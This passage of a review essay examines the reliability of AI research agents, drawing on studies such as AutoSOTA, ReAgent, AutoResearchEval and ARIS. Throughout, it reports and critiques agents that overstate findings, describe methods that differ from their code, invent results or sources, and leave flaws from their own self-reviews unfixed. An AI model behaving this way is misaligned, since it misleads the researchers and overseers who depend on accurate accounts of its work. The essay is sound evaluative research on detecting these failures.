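The omission matters less here than in most papers, because the agents reported that their detector performed worse than simpler ones, and adding a stronger detector to the comparison wouldn't have changed that. If they had claimed theirs was the best way to detect jailbreaks, the missing detectors would have been a serious problem.

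Sometimes the missing baseline is the simplest one. Cornell is an old dataset of linked web pages. Ritzert found that in 57.3% of papers, every method that used the links scored below the best known result on Cornell for a plain neural network that ignores them. A paper that leaves out the plain network, or runs a poor version of it, could attribute accuracy to the links when it comes from the text of the pages.

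Even a comparison with a sound baseline can be uninformative. In WM-1, the agents tested their method on FrozenLake, a small game about crossing ice without falling into a hole. Both the new method and the baseline almost never fell in, so the new method had almost no room to do better. The agents could have discovered this by running the baseline first and asking how much it could improve, but not by only reproducing its score.

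### Overexcitement

Trehan and Chopra use "overexcitement" for the agents' habit of declaring success despite obvious failures and overstating their contributions. The SALVO report is their main example from the experiments. In a draft of the jailbreak paper, Claude Code called the work "the first ever comprehensive assessment" of its detection method, although it had tested only one version, on few datasets and against few baselines. It also claimed "seminal contributions" regardless of the results.

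The published paper is much more careful, and its abstract limits the conclusion to "this SE variant", meaning the version of the detector that the agents tested. But Trehan and Chopra had edited the drafts with Claude Code, partly to tone down such claims, and had stepped in when the agents failed to flag degenerate output. The published wording is therefore poor evidence of what the agents would have claimed by themselves. (On the conference's checklist, the humans nevertheless rated the writing as at least 95% AI.)

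The edited paper may still overreach in its title, which attributes the failure of this kind of detection to "stronger alignment", meaning more effective safety training. The agents' revised plan was to support this claim by showing that the detector did worse on a model with 72 billion parameters than on smaller ones. But larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways besides safety training, so that comparison alone couldn't show that alignment was the cause.

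The pattern also appears outside this pipeline. Bianchi and colleagues report that human co-authors on other Agents4Science papers complained that models claimed significance on weak evidence. Neither source reports how often this happened, and Trehan and Chopra say they identified their failure modes by observation, without measuring them.

Trehan and Chopra suggest that overexcitement comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings. They think it rewards models for being agreeable, which biases them towards optimistic readings of results, but they ran no experiment to test this hypothesis. Peters and Chin-Yee also suspected this training of encouraging overbroad summaries.

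Another plausible explanation is that the model picked up the habit without any human ratings, by imitating published papers, which mostly report successes. The task could also have encouraged overclaiming, because a paper needs a contribution and the SALVO run had none. The evaluation agent's harsh verdict doesn't help decide between these explanations, because that agent was a different model with instructions to look for faults. A better test would be to give logs of the same failed runs to versions of one model from before and after this stage of training, and count how often each reports success.

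## Right numbers from a method that was not the one described: the AutoSOTA repositories

The bugs in the SALVO experiment left the baseline with a score low enough to make a careful reader suspicious. When code runs and scores well, readers have less reason to check whether it implements the method described in the write-up. Shen and colleagues (2026) checked whether code matched its description in 96 repositories from AutoSOTA, a system of agents that modifies published machine-learning code to raise its scores. The reported result was reproducible in 33 of them, but in eight of those 33, the code didn't match its description.

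### How AutoSOTA works

*AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes eight agents that start from a conference paper and its public code, both written by humans. The agents get the code running and measure its score. They then propose changes, edit the code, rerun the evaluation and keep the best-scoring version. This took about five hours per paper and improved the main score for 105 of 125 papers.

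A supervising agent enforces "red lines" that forbid the other agents from, for example, editing the evaluation script, training on test data or hard-coding predictions. These rules guard against invalid scores, but none requires the description of a change to match the code. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checks are "results-centric" and may miss code that departs from the method.

The agents also keep a file of ideas and their outcomes. An agent picks an idea, implements it, and debugs the code until it runs. If the code ends up doing something different from the original idea, the write-up could easily still use the old label. Shen and colleagues likewise think that repeated revisions can cause mismatches without any intent to fabricate.

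### What the audit found

Shen and colleagues started with 188 repositories and excluded 92 as unsuitable for auditing. They warn that this filtering may bias their rates, which describe only the remaining 96. If the excluded repositories were the most carelessly documented, the rate for the whole collection would be higher.

To establish which repositories had inconsistencies, three Claude models searched for candidates and three of the study's authors checked each one. The authors also inspected the repositories in which the models had found nothing. Combining their counts gives:

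| | Result reproduced | Result not reproduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 25 | 43 | 68 |
| At least one inconsistency | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 33 | 63 | 96 |

A check that only reran the code would have passed all eight repositories in the lower left cell. A successful rerun was also little evidence that the method was described correctly. Inconsistencies affected 24% of the repositories whose results reproduced and 32% of those whose results didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

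The reason is simple. A program's score depends on what goes into it:

score = f(code, data, seed)

The write-up isn't one of the inputs. Someone could replace every sentence in it and the program would still print the same number.

The inconsistencies were of several kinds, and one repository could have more than one:

| Kind | Count |
|---|---|
| Substantive difference between the description and the code | 10 |
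| Leakage of test data or labels | 7 |
| Fabricated experimental settings | 4 |
| Described component missing from the code | 4 |
| Placeholder code | 1 |
| Hard-coded results | 1 |
| Fabricated datasets | 0 |
| Other | 6 |

"Other" covers problems such as missing dependencies, undocumented settings and exposed credentials. The named kinds add up to only 27, so at least one of the 28 repositories must be included only for an "other" problem, which may have nothing to do with a misdescribed method. The table covers all 28 together, so it doesn't show which kinds affected the eight that reproduced. But a rerun could match the reported score despite most of these faults. A hard-coded result is the extreme case, because a program that just prints the reported score will reproduce it exactly.

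Other systems have this problem too. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports "fictional method sections" among the faults found in an audit of 75 agent-written papers, and the mismatches that Zhang and colleagues counted in ResearchArena include claimed components that are missing from the code.

### Propensity features and S-learners

One of the misdescribed repositories is evidently AutoSOTA's modification of CausalPFN. *CausalPFN* (2025) introduced a prior-fitted network, like TabPFN, that estimates the effects of a treatment from observational data. AutoSOTA tested its version on IHDP, a standard dataset based on a real programme for premature infants. The outcomes in it are simulated, so the true effect for each child is known. The measure of error is

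PEHE = √( (1/n) Σ (τ̂ᵢ − τᵢ)² )

where τᵢ is the true effect for child *i* and τ̂ᵢ is the estimate. According to the repository, "propensity-feature augmentation" with robust ensembling reduced this error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, an improvement of about 16%.

A propensity score is the probability that someone with characteristics *x* receives the treatment:

e(x) = P(T = 1 | X = x)

The propensity score, a person's estimated probability of being treated, is useful because treated and untreated people in observational data often differ in other ways. Propensity-feature augmentation adds this score to the data as an extra column.

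An S-learner (the S stands for "single") trains one model to predict the outcome from a person's characteristics and treatment together. It then makes two predictions for the same person, with and without the treatment, and subtracts:

τ̂(x) = μ̂(x, 1) − μ̂(x, 0)

Suppose a child had a 30% chance of being in the programme, and a model predicts a test score of 95 with the programme and 90 without it. The propensity feature for this child is 0.3, and the S-learner's estimate of the effect is 5 points. The propensity describes who gets the treatment and can be calculated without knowing anyone's test score, whereas the effect estimate comes from a model of the test scores.

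ReAgent, the automated auditor that Shen and colleagues built, inspected the evaluation code and found an S-learner augmentation instead of the propensity feature. The code presumably gave CausalPFN the S-learner's output as extra information.

The figure of 0.1539 can be accurate even if the explanation is false. Propensity features can't have caused an improvement in an experiment that didn't include them. The experiment isn't evidence against them either, since they might have helped, done nothing or increased the error. A researcher who read the write-up and added propensity scores to another model might gain nothing, and would have no reason to try the S-learner. The researcher might also conclude that CausalPFN had been underusing information about who gets treated, which this experiment didn't test.

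Replacing "propensity feature" with "S-learner" would correct the description but still not establish what caused the improvement. The guide to Tsinghua FIB Lab's public collection, *AutoSota* (2026), lists two further changes: averaging over models fitted to random subsets of the data, and mixing predictions made at seven temperature settings. Averaging often reduces error by itself, so an ablation would have to test the S-learner and the averaging separately.

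The guide's summary also credits a propensity feature. The lab describes its summaries as hand-authored, so a person may have introduced the mistake or copied it from the agents' notes. The audit is therefore better evidence that the description was wrong than that an agent caused the error.

The same guide also differs from the AutoSOTA paper on how another result was achieved. AutoSOTA sped up FR-Spec, a method for generating text faster, from 674.58 to 765.27 tokens per second. In the paper, Li and colleagues write that fixing a bug produced the largest gain and that adjusting the configuration added only a little. In the guide, Tsinghua FIB Lab lists the adjusted settings first and unspecified "stability issues" second. The code should run at the same speed whichever account is right, so rerunning it can't settle the question, but timing each change separately could.

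### How ReAgent audits a repository

ReAgent compares the write-up with the code and also runs the code:

1. It extracts claims about methods, settings and results from the write-up and puts them in a structured form.
2. It binds each claim to the parts of the repository that should implement it.
3. It inspects that code and its configuration to see whether they match the claim. Shen and colleagues call this static auditing.
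4. It runs the relevant experiments and compares the output with the reported results, which is dynamic auditing.
5. It combines the verdicts and the evidence for them in one report.

For CausalPFN, an auditor traces the words "propensity-feature augmentation" to the evaluation code in the first two steps and finds the S-learner in the third. The repository fails the audit even if the fourth step reproduces 0.1539 exactly.

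A failed run doesn't always mean that the reported number is false. One repository reported an image quality score (PSNR) of 32.24, but ReAgent got 30.66. The file that should have contained the model's weights was a web page, so ReAgent couldn't run the full pipeline and labelled the result "blocked" instead of "mismatched". Most failures in this part of the audit had similarly practical causes, such as missing data or a broken evaluation pipeline.

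Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with two other auditors, all using GPT-5.4. One was OpenAI's Codex, a general coding agent. The other, Static-Audit, adapted the auditing method that Luo and colleagues had developed for faults such as data leakage. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Auditor | Inconsistent repositories flagged (of 28) | Consistent ones flagged (of 68) | Inspection correct | Rerun verdict correct | Both correct |
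|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 78.1% | 90.6% | 70.8% |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 41.7% | 79.2% | 35.4% |
| Static-Audit | 28 | 66 | 31.3% | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Static-Audit caught every inconsistent repository because it flagged 94 of the 96 repositories. Luo and colleagues hadn't designed it to compare claims with code, which partly explains this result. Codex flagged 68% of the inconsistent repositories and 69% of the consistent ones, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart.

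ReAgent's flags were informative. About 59% of the repositories it flagged were inconsistent, twice the rate in the whole sample, and it caught seven of the eight inconsistent repositories that would have passed a rerun. Its overall accuracy of 78.1% was not much higher than the 70.8% (68 of 96 repositories) that an auditor would have scored by flagging nothing, but that auditor would have missed every inconsistent repository.

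Codex did better at rerunning experiments, but it sometimes took shortcuts. In one case it ran a simplified version of an experiment because of limited computing power, and wrongly concluded that the reported improvement could not be verified. ReAgent ran the official evaluation and got the reported score.

These results may overstate how well all three auditors did. Each verdict covered a whole repository, so an auditor could get credit for flagging an inconsistent repository for the wrong reason. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) used a harder test, in which a model had to identify the particular discrepancy between a paper and its code. The best of 22 models found only 46.7% of 92 real discrepancies.

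The models had particular trouble with details that the paper left out. ReAgent may share this weakness, because it starts from the claims in the write-up, and no claim leads it to a step that the write-up never mentions. *Dude* (2026) describes an auditor that also searches from the code to the paper. One agent picks out notable steps in the code, and another discards the trivial ones and looks for the rest in the paper.

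Preventing mismatches may be easier than finding them later. XCIENTIST, the system in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), uses "validation contracts" that specify the implementation, comparisons and files required at each stage. In an audit of three projects, between 3.6% and 16.7% of its claims were mismatched or unverifiable, and it did better than three other systems in every comparison. Most of its advantage came from fewer unverifiable claims, so the audit is good evidence that XCIENTIST keeps better records but weaker evidence that it describes its methods more accurately.

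### Consistent repositories with weak experiments

Shen and colleagues state clearly that ReAgent checks whether a repository supports its write-up, not whether the science is valid. A repository can pass and still contain a badly designed experiment or a wrong conclusion. AutoSOTA's published results include several that a consistency check could approve:

- On a vehicle-routing problem, AutoSOTA cut the gap to the best solution from 0.914% to 0.444%, while the running time rose from 3.7 to 103 seconds. Li and colleagues disclose this, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better method and how much from 28 times as much time.
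- Tsinghua FIB Lab explains that a 2.69% gain in a project on interpreting language models came from switching the headline metric. The description may be completely accurate, but choosing a different metric doesn't improve the method.
- The score that ReAgent confirmed and Codex didn't was an AUROC of 99.42, up from 99.31 after twelve rounds of optimisation. AutoSOTA keeps the best-scoring version, so a gain of 0.11 points may be partly luck.

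Catching these problems requires an audit of scope and inference, which a later section on the ARIS pipeline covers.

### One source of repositories and no human comparison

Shen and colleagues used only AutoSOTA because it was the only system they found that publishes write-ups and code together on a large scale. Using a single source keeps the comparison between auditors simple, but the rates may not apply to other agents. The collection also includes only projects that AutoSOTA recorded as successes. Even for AutoSOTA, eight out of 33 is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 42%.

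AutoSOTA's agents edit human code, so some of the faults, such as data leakage, may have come from the original repositories. An agent that wrote all its own code would not inherit bugs this way, but it would have to describe more code that it had written itself.

The audit included no human-written repositories for comparison, and humans also misdescribe their methods. In an example from Baumgärtner and Gurevych, a paper describes scaling and shifting a network's internal values by learned amounts, but doesn't mention that the code first squeezes both amounts into the range from 0 to 1. Baumgärtner and Gurevych suggest that such discrepancies arise when different people write the paper and the code, when authors simplify the text for readability, or when nobody updates the manuscript after late changes to the code. The last explanation is close to what may have happened in AutoSOTA.

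Baumgärtner and Gurevych's data allow only a very rough comparison with the AutoSOTA repositories. From 171 reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce a published paper, they confirmed 50 discrepancies, so at most 29% of the reports contained one. Shen and colleagues found inconsistencies in 29% of the AutoSOTA repositories. The match is a coincidence, because the two studies measured quite different things. Baumgärtner and Gurevych excluded bugs and some mismatched settings, and they could count only discrepancies that someone had noticed and written down. The figures can't show whether agents are better or worse than people at describing their methods.

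A fairer test would be to audit each AutoSOTA repository alongside the human-written repository it came from. Each pair would share a topic and most of its code, and the comparison would also show which faults the agents had added.

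## Flaws found and conclusions kept: 800 runs in AutoResearchEval

An agent can notice a serious problem, write it down, and still leave its conclusion unchanged. Fei and colleagues call this the most common failure in AutoResearchEval, their August 2026 collection of 800 research runs, and they found it in 82.5% of the runs. In the AutoSOTA repositories, by contrast, the agents may never have noticed that a write-up described the wrong technique.

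### The tasks, the agents and the judge

Fei and colleagues built 100 tasks from published research in seven fields, including medicine, physics and geophysics. Seventy are open-ended. In these, the agent learns what the field believed and what remained unexplained, but not what the source paper did or concluded. The other 30 have a measurable target, such as the best published score.

Eight systems attempted each task once. Six ran in Anthropic's Claude Code software, each with a different model: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2, MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.7 Max. The other two were GPT-5 mini in Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Gemini CLI. Each run had up to four hours to go from an idea to a finished report and a review of that report. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

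The judge was another agent, running Claude Opus 5. It could read the code, logs, data and report from a run, and repeat cheap calculations. It first listed every problem it could support with evidence. A second pass then matched each problem to one of 45 failure patterns, which experts had compiled by reading trajectories. These are the patterns that matter most here, with one kind of fabrication for contrast:

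| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Found a severe flaw in self-review but did not fix it | 82.5% |
| Exaggerated findings and buried negative results | 78.1% |
| Drew a conclusion that the method does not support | 77.5% |
| Described a method that differs from the code | 72.1% |
| Omitted a critical limitation | 62.2% |
| Made a claim that cannot be traced to any run | 60.5% |
| Invented a result | 15.6% |

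Engineering faults such as crashes and broken files made up only 7.9% of all the failures.

### The building-energy run

In one run, the agent had to forecast how much energy a building's heating and cooling would use. The question was whether a small, interpretable model could beat a deep network. Such a model would be useful for cheap devices installed on site.

Most of the work was sound. The agent downloaded real data, split them in time order and kept the test period out of its preprocessing. It then compared an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, with two generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each input so a person can see what each contributes. The abstract opened with the result that the smaller GAM's error was 22.4% lower than the LSTM's.

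The arithmetic was correct, but the LSTM had barely learned anything. Its R² was 0.076, where

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

compares the model's squared errors with those from always predicting the average. The LSTM had removed only 7.6% of that squared error. The agent itself noted that values above 0.6 are typical.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how a working LSTM would have compared. Fei and colleagues don't say which measure of error the 22.4% refers to. If it is root-mean-square error, and always predicting the average counts as 100, the forecasts compare like this:

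| Forecast | R² | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average | 0 | 100 |
| LSTM as trained | 0.076 | 96 |
| Slim GAM | 0.44 | 75 |
| LSTM at the bottom of the typical range | 0.60 | 63 |

On this reading, an ordinary LSTM would have beaten the GAM by about 15%, so the conclusion could well be backwards. If the 22.4% refers to squared error, the GAM did even worse, with an R² of about 0.28.

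The agent recognized the problem without this calculation. In the review it appended to its report, it wrote that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "therefore uninterpretable". It also asked for a comparison with naive persistence, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one. It then finished without running that comparison, retraining the LSTM or changing the abstract.

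Fei and colleagues say that either repair would have taken a single line. That is true of adding the persistence forecast, but retraining the LSTM would help only if the agent first found out why the LSTM had failed. The persistence forecast would have shown whether the GAM was useful, but it wouldn't have justified the claim about deep networks. Removing the 22.4% figure from the abstract would have required no computing.

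The claim and the objection were in the same document, so a reader could catch this overreach without the logs, but not from the abstract alone. If the agent had submitted the paper without its review, the R² could still have made a reader suspicious, if the paper reported it.

Fei and colleagues don't name the model used in this run. Their published list of 100 tasks includes no task on building energy, so the run may not be one of the 800. Several of their other worked examples have no match in the list either.

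### Claims with and without a run behind them

Fei and colleagues consider it more serious for an agent to report work it never did than to run an experiment and conclude too much from it.

GPT-5 mini reported that removing half of a small neural network's connections cut its estimated energy use to about 596 picojoules, but no run produced that figure. The result file, which a reviewer would need to discover this, gave 1,191.4 picojoules both before and after the removal. The agent had apparently halved the number in the text, assuming that hardware would skip the missing connections.

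DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed that a new image-processing step gave a "9.8× improvement" in object detection. It did run the experiment, and the score rose from 0.015 to 0.150 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both detectors were close to useless, and the new one also had 1.5 times as many parameters. The ratio is correct, but it doesn't show that the step would improve a working detector.

Claude Sonnet 5 counted the documents that mentioned three technologies together. It found 29, compared with about 51 expected if the terms were independent, and concluded that this confirmed "quantitatively" that researchers had studied the three in isolation. But terms in a varied collection are rarely independent, because specialised literatures form clusters. Three narrow terms could easily appear together less often than independence would imply, whatever researchers in the area are doing.

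The taxonomy classes the last two cases differently, the detector as a failure of integrity and the document count as a failure of grounding, meaning a gap between a claim and its evidence. For a reviewer they are the same problem, because in both the numbers are real but the conclusion goes beyond what they support. The 78.1% and 77.5% in the table therefore both mostly measure overreach, and which family a case falls in depends on how the judge read it.

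### Invented results and unsupported claims across models

Every system attempted the same 100 tasks, so these counts are also percentages:

| Model | Conclusion not supported by method | Exaggerated or buried results | Claim not traceable to a run | Flaw found and left | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80 | 86 | 49 | 84 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 77 | 46 | 82 | 3 |
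| GLM 5.2 | 72 | 72 | 51 | 84 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 73 | 69 | 66 | 87 | 6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 81 | 81 | 61 | 84 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81 | 88 | 66 | 60 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81 | 72 | 68 | 87 | 29 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 77 | 80 | 77 | 92 | 36 |

The last column varies twelvefold, but the differences in the first are so small that they could easily be due to chance. Opus 4.8 invented results in only 3 runs but exaggerated or buried results in 86, more than any other model except Gemini. A low rate of fabrication is therefore poor evidence that an agent's conclusions are sound.

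Fei and colleagues state the contrast more broadly, writing that unsupported claims, including those with no run behind them, appear "at nearly the same rate" in all eight systems. But the number of claims with no run behind them ranges from 46 to 77, far too wide a spread for chance, and the two Claude models have the fewest. The evidence better supports the conclusion that stronger models report less work they never did, but still conclude too much from the work they did do.

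Some forms of invention were not rare. GPT-5 mini seldom invented results, but it used fabricated or untraceable sources in 61 runs. Opus 4.8 used such sources in 17.

Gemini's lower count for flaws found and left could reflect missed flaws, because an agent has to find a flaw before it can leave it. The judge called Gemini's self-reviews superficial in 54 runs, but superficial reviews may not explain the difference, since GPT-5 mini had 60 of them and still left known flaws in 87 runs.

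### How far to trust the rates

Fei and colleagues had three experts label 50 of the runs and compared the judge's labels with theirs. The judge caught 80.7% of the failures the experts marked, and 85.4% of its labels were correct. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75.

That is good agreement, but the same figures raise a question about the full collection. Suppose the experts marked a share *p* of all the possible failures, 45 for each run. The judge's missed failures and false labels would then add up to

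(1 − 0.807)p + 0.807p(1/0.854 − 1) ≈ 0.33p

of the possible failures. Its overall accuracy was 92.1%, so this must equal 0.079, which makes *p* about 0.24. That is about 11 failures per run according to the experts, and about 10 according to the judge. Across all 800 runs, however, the judge assigned an average of 16.

This calculation assumes that Fei and colleagues pooled all the labels before computing the scores. The scores of a simpler judge they also tested support this assumption, because they imply the same number for the experts. A sample drawn from all eight systems is unlikely to differ this much from the full collection by chance. Perhaps the judge applied labels more readily in the full collection, or the team counted failures differently in the comparison. Either way, the agreement on 50 runs is weaker evidence for the published rates than it appears.

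The judge's instructions also called for long lists, with 25 to 40 distinct problems in most runs. The standard minimum included three problems about self-review. If a checking program rejected a list, the next attempt needed at least five more problems than the last. Only four of the six self-review patterns were common, so a quota of three problems probably raised the rate for each of them. As safeguards, the judge had to give evidence for the problems it listed and credit the agent's strengths, and the labelling pass could discard a problem that fitted no pattern. The listed problems may mostly be real, but the quota gives little reason to think they were all serious.

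The meaning of the 82.5% figure depends heavily on how serious the flaws were. Under the published prompt, agents had to review their reports as a sceptical peer would and name "the single weakest point in the argument". Even an excellent paper has a weakest point, so an agent that followed the prompt would always leave a written flaw for the judge to assess. The judge also had a specific rule against giving credit for a flaw that the agent had named but not corrected. Fei and colleagues don't report agreement for individual patterns, and they treat the group that includes this one as less reliable because identifying its patterns requires judging the agent's reasoning.

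Some of the judge's criticisms were unfair. GLM 5.2 ranked the barriers that keep small companies from adopting digital technology, using weights it had set by hand. It listed five limitations in its report but left out that these weights had determined the ranking, and the judge rightly objected. The judge also faulted GLM 5.2 for not disclosing that it had failed to calculate the source paper's main quantity, a prediction error. But Fei and colleagues had withheld that quantity from the agents, so GLM 5.2 couldn't be expected to mention it.

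The judge could also have undercounted overreach. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that agents reviewing 72 student projects reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation, and a judge with the same weakness would miss some overreach. The same paper notes that models have favoured their own outputs when reviewing. Here a Claude model was the judge and Claude Opus 4.8 received the fewest failures overall, though its work may have been better.

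The existence of the behaviour is much more certain than its frequency. The building-energy report explicitly contradicts itself, and readers can see this without relying on the judge. *Position* (2026), a smaller study, also documents agents defending general claims that their own data contradicted. It covers one simulated domain with five runs per prompt, and states that this can't establish how common the behaviour is.

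The collection includes no human papers scored by the same judge. Fei and colleagues assert without evidence that people, unlike these agents, must repair a faulty baseline before they publish, but earlier examples of weak baselines in published work suggest that many papers are published without that repair. Human authors also don't normally attach a candid review to their own papers, so one who had the same doubts about an LSTM might leave no record of them for a judge to count. Running the judge on the source papers that have public code would at least give a human comparison for the other patterns, such as exaggeration and omitted limitations.

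### Why the review changed nothing

According to Fei and colleagues, agents identify flaws correctly but leave them unfixed because a self-review is "just more text", which the same model writes during the same run. Nothing in the system requires the agent to change the report in response.

The prompt supports this explanation. It called for the review last, after the abstract and conclusion, and for the agent to append it to the report, but not for a revision. It did include an instruction to hedge the one-sentence conclusion in the result file if the evidence was weak, so agents had some direction to act on their doubts. But many may have considered the job done once they had written the review.

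Time pressure may also have mattered. An agent that discovers a broken baseline at the end of a four-hour run may be unable to repair it. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because they didn't compare failures with the time remaining. But time pressure is a poor reason to leave the abstract unchanged, since deleting a sentence takes seconds.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 calculated an energy difference of about 2.0 kcal/mol between two mirror-image arrangements of molecules, compared with exactly zero in a control. In its review, the agent noted that the control had to be zero because of how it had set up the sampling. It also noted that individual energies varied by about 9 kcal/mol and that one seed reversed the sign. It still called the difference "robust" in its conclusion. The run received full marks on an automated score for agreement with the source paper,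 so a system that checked only the answer would have accepted it.

Fei and colleagues also attribute the deficit to the models, because the same patterns recur in all eight systems. Their design can't separate the effect of the model from that of the software framework, since no model ran in two frameworks and six of the eight systems shared one. A prompt that asks for a review but not a revision could also produce the same failure in every system. A simple test would be to add one sentence telling the agent to revise its report, then repeat some of the runs.

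### Making the review count

Fei and colleagues infer that the system should refuse a report until either the result or the claim changes. They acknowledge that they didn't test this remedy and that it can work only for problems someone has written down. If the agent never thinks of a second hypothesis, for example, the system has nothing to enforce.

Work on other systems gives some reason for optimism. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when only its prompt governed it, but none passed verification. Once the system itself enforced verification, the agent's claimed successes matched its verified ones. But checking whether an agent has completed a task is easier than checking whether a conclusion follows from a result.

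*XScientist* (2026) describes a research system in which a manuscript may claim an improvement over a baseline only if the records contain a completed run with the stated dataset, metric and baseline. This rule would stop an agent from claiming a comparison it never made. The building-energy claim would probably pass, because the agent had trained and tested the LSTM. To stop that claim, the system would have to act on the review's findings about the run.

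Under a binding rule, an agent that reviews itself might write milder reviews, because calling its own finding uninterpretable would mean more work, which it currently doesn't. A separate reviewer has less reason to hold back. In the SALVO experiment, a different agent judged the set-up to be broken, and the claim of success never reached a paper.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* used a separate reviewer and required the writing model to respond to its findings. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote five papers. Claude Opus 5.5 recomputed each draft's results from the run's records and produced a numbered list of findings, and GPT-6.1 Sol then had two hours to respond and submit a final version. GPT-6.1 Sol adopted all 40 findings at least in part and rewrote its abstracts. This is encouraging, but five runs with no comparison group can't show how much the required response contributed, and the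 reviewer didn't check the final versions. GPT-6.1 Sol is newer than any model in AutoResearchEval, yet the reviewer still found problems of interpretation in its drafts, which fits the prediction by Fei and colleagues that stronger models alone are unlikely to eliminate unsupported claims.

An agent can adopt a finding "in part" by adding a caveat, which is how the TabPFN agent tended to answer criticism. Caveats can also make a paper harder to follow. Research & Development World reported that David Africa found the agents' papers "dense and heavily hedged", sometimes so much that the prose obscured what the agents had done. If the system checks only that the report has changed, an agent could pass the check by adding another paragraph of limitations while leaving "22.4% lower than the LSTM" at the top of the abstract. The reviewer therefore needs to name the sentence that a flaw affects,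 and the system needs to check that sentence.

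## Reviewing the step from results to claims: the ARIS pipeline and tests of auditors

ARIS, an open-source system for doing machine-learning research with AI agents, can check individual sentences in this way. It keeps a claim ledger, a file that lists each claim with the results that support, qualify or contradict it. In *ARIS*, Yang, Li and Li (2026) aim to prevent what they call "plausible unsupported success", in which the results may be real but the claims go further than the evidence.

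### An executor and a reviewer

In ARIS, an executor model runs the experiments and writes the paper, and a reviewer model criticises both. By default the two come from different families, usually Anthropic's Claude as executor and OpenAI's GPT as reviewer, because a model may overlook the kinds of mistake it tends to make.

The executor gives the reviewer file paths and a question, but no summary of the work. A reviewer who started from a summary would be judging the executor's account of the work. Some reviews, including the final check of the manuscript, start a new conversation each time. The developers report on the ARIS project page that scores in a real NeurIPS project rose from 3 to 8 out of 10 when the same conversation continued from round to round. They think the reviewer had begun defending its earlier criticism instead of judging the current draft. That doesn't quite explain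 the rise, since a reviewer defending harsh criticism should keep the score low. Perhaps the reviewer was giving credit for each change it had asked for.

### The classifier goes through the audit

The agent in the image-classifier example might claim from its two runs, at 81.2% and 80.1%, that the new term "improves image classifiers".

In the first stage, the reviewer reads the evaluation code and result files. It looks for reference answers that a model made up, scores scaled by the model's own predictions, numbers that don't match the files, metrics that the code never computed, and claims broader than the tests. The classifier has only the last of these faults. *experiment audit*, a published copy of the instructions for this stage, tells the reviewer to check how many datasets and seeds the agent used and whether they support words such as "comprehensive" or "robust". The reviewer gives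 a warning for overbroad language and a failure for a mismatched number.

In the second stage, the executor collects the results and asks the reviewer whether they support the claim. The instructions, *result-to-claim*, include the rule that "a single positive result on one dataset does not support a general claim". With the fields from those instructions, the ledger entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
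|---|---|
| Intended claim | The new term improves image classifiers |
| Claim supported | Partial |
| What the results support | With seed 0, one classifier scored 81.2% with the term and 80.1% without it on one test set |
| What they don't support | A gain with other seeds, on other datasets or in other classifiers |
| Missing evidence | More seeds for both versions, a list of every run, other datasets and network designs |
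| Suggested revision | "In one run each, the classifier scored 81.2% with the new term and 80.1% without it" |
| Next experiments | Four more seeds for each version, then the same comparison on four other datasets |
| Confidence in the verdict | High |
| Integrity status | Warning: one dataset, one seed, general wording |

A strict reviewer might answer "no" instead of "partial", because one run of each version doesn't establish an improvement even on this dataset. But ARIS records a "no" as "invalidated", and the executor then notes what not to try again and considers moving to another idea. That would be the wrong response, since nobody has shown that the term doesn't work. None of the three verdicts fits well when the agent hasn't tested a claim properly.

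In the third stage, a new reviewer with no memory of the project compares the finished manuscript's quantitative claims with the ledger and the raw files. It looks for wrong numbers, settings that differ from the configuration files, faulty averages, the best seed's result presented as typical, and claims that are too broad. ARIS's *paper-claim-audit skill* gives the example of a paper that uses "consistently outperforms" after tests on only two datasets.

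This reviewer would mark 81.2 and 80.1 as exact matches. It should mark "improves image classifiers" as a scope overclaim if that phrase were still in the abstract. It could also detect that the agent had reported only the best of twenty seeds, if the agent had kept the logs for the other nineteen.

The second stage does the most to judge whether the results support the claims, but it is also the easiest to mislead. The executor pastes the key numbers and known caveats into the reviewer's prompt, which undermines the rule about supplying only file paths. If the executor left out nineteen runs, the reviewer could judge honestly but from a misleading selection of results. The third stage reads the files directly, but it concentrates on claims with numbers, so it might miss a sentence such as "the new term makes classifiers more reliable".

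The audit also has limited power to stop a paper. Yang and colleagues describe the first stage as advisory, though a claim can't count as fully supported while the experiment behind it has a failed audit. At the higher settings, ARIS labels a paper "submission-ready" only if it passes the manuscript check and separate checks on proofs and citations, but these requirements don't include the result-to-claim verdict.

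### One overnight run

The main evidence that ARIS works comes from one paper. In about eight hours, the system completed four rounds of review, ran more than 20 GPU experiments and removed claims the evidence didn't support. The reviewer's score rose from 5 to 7.5 out of 10. The largest gain, 1.5 points, came in the first round, when the executor fixed a mismatch between the assumptions and the model and softened the claims. The last half-point came from a round of formatting fixes, so the score partly measures presentation.

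The score is weak evidence because ARIS revises a paper until the score passes a threshold. The developers acknowledge on the ARIS project page that high scores are an expected result of this loop. Outside experts could provide better evidence by counting how many of the removed claims were really unsupported and how many unsupported claims remained.

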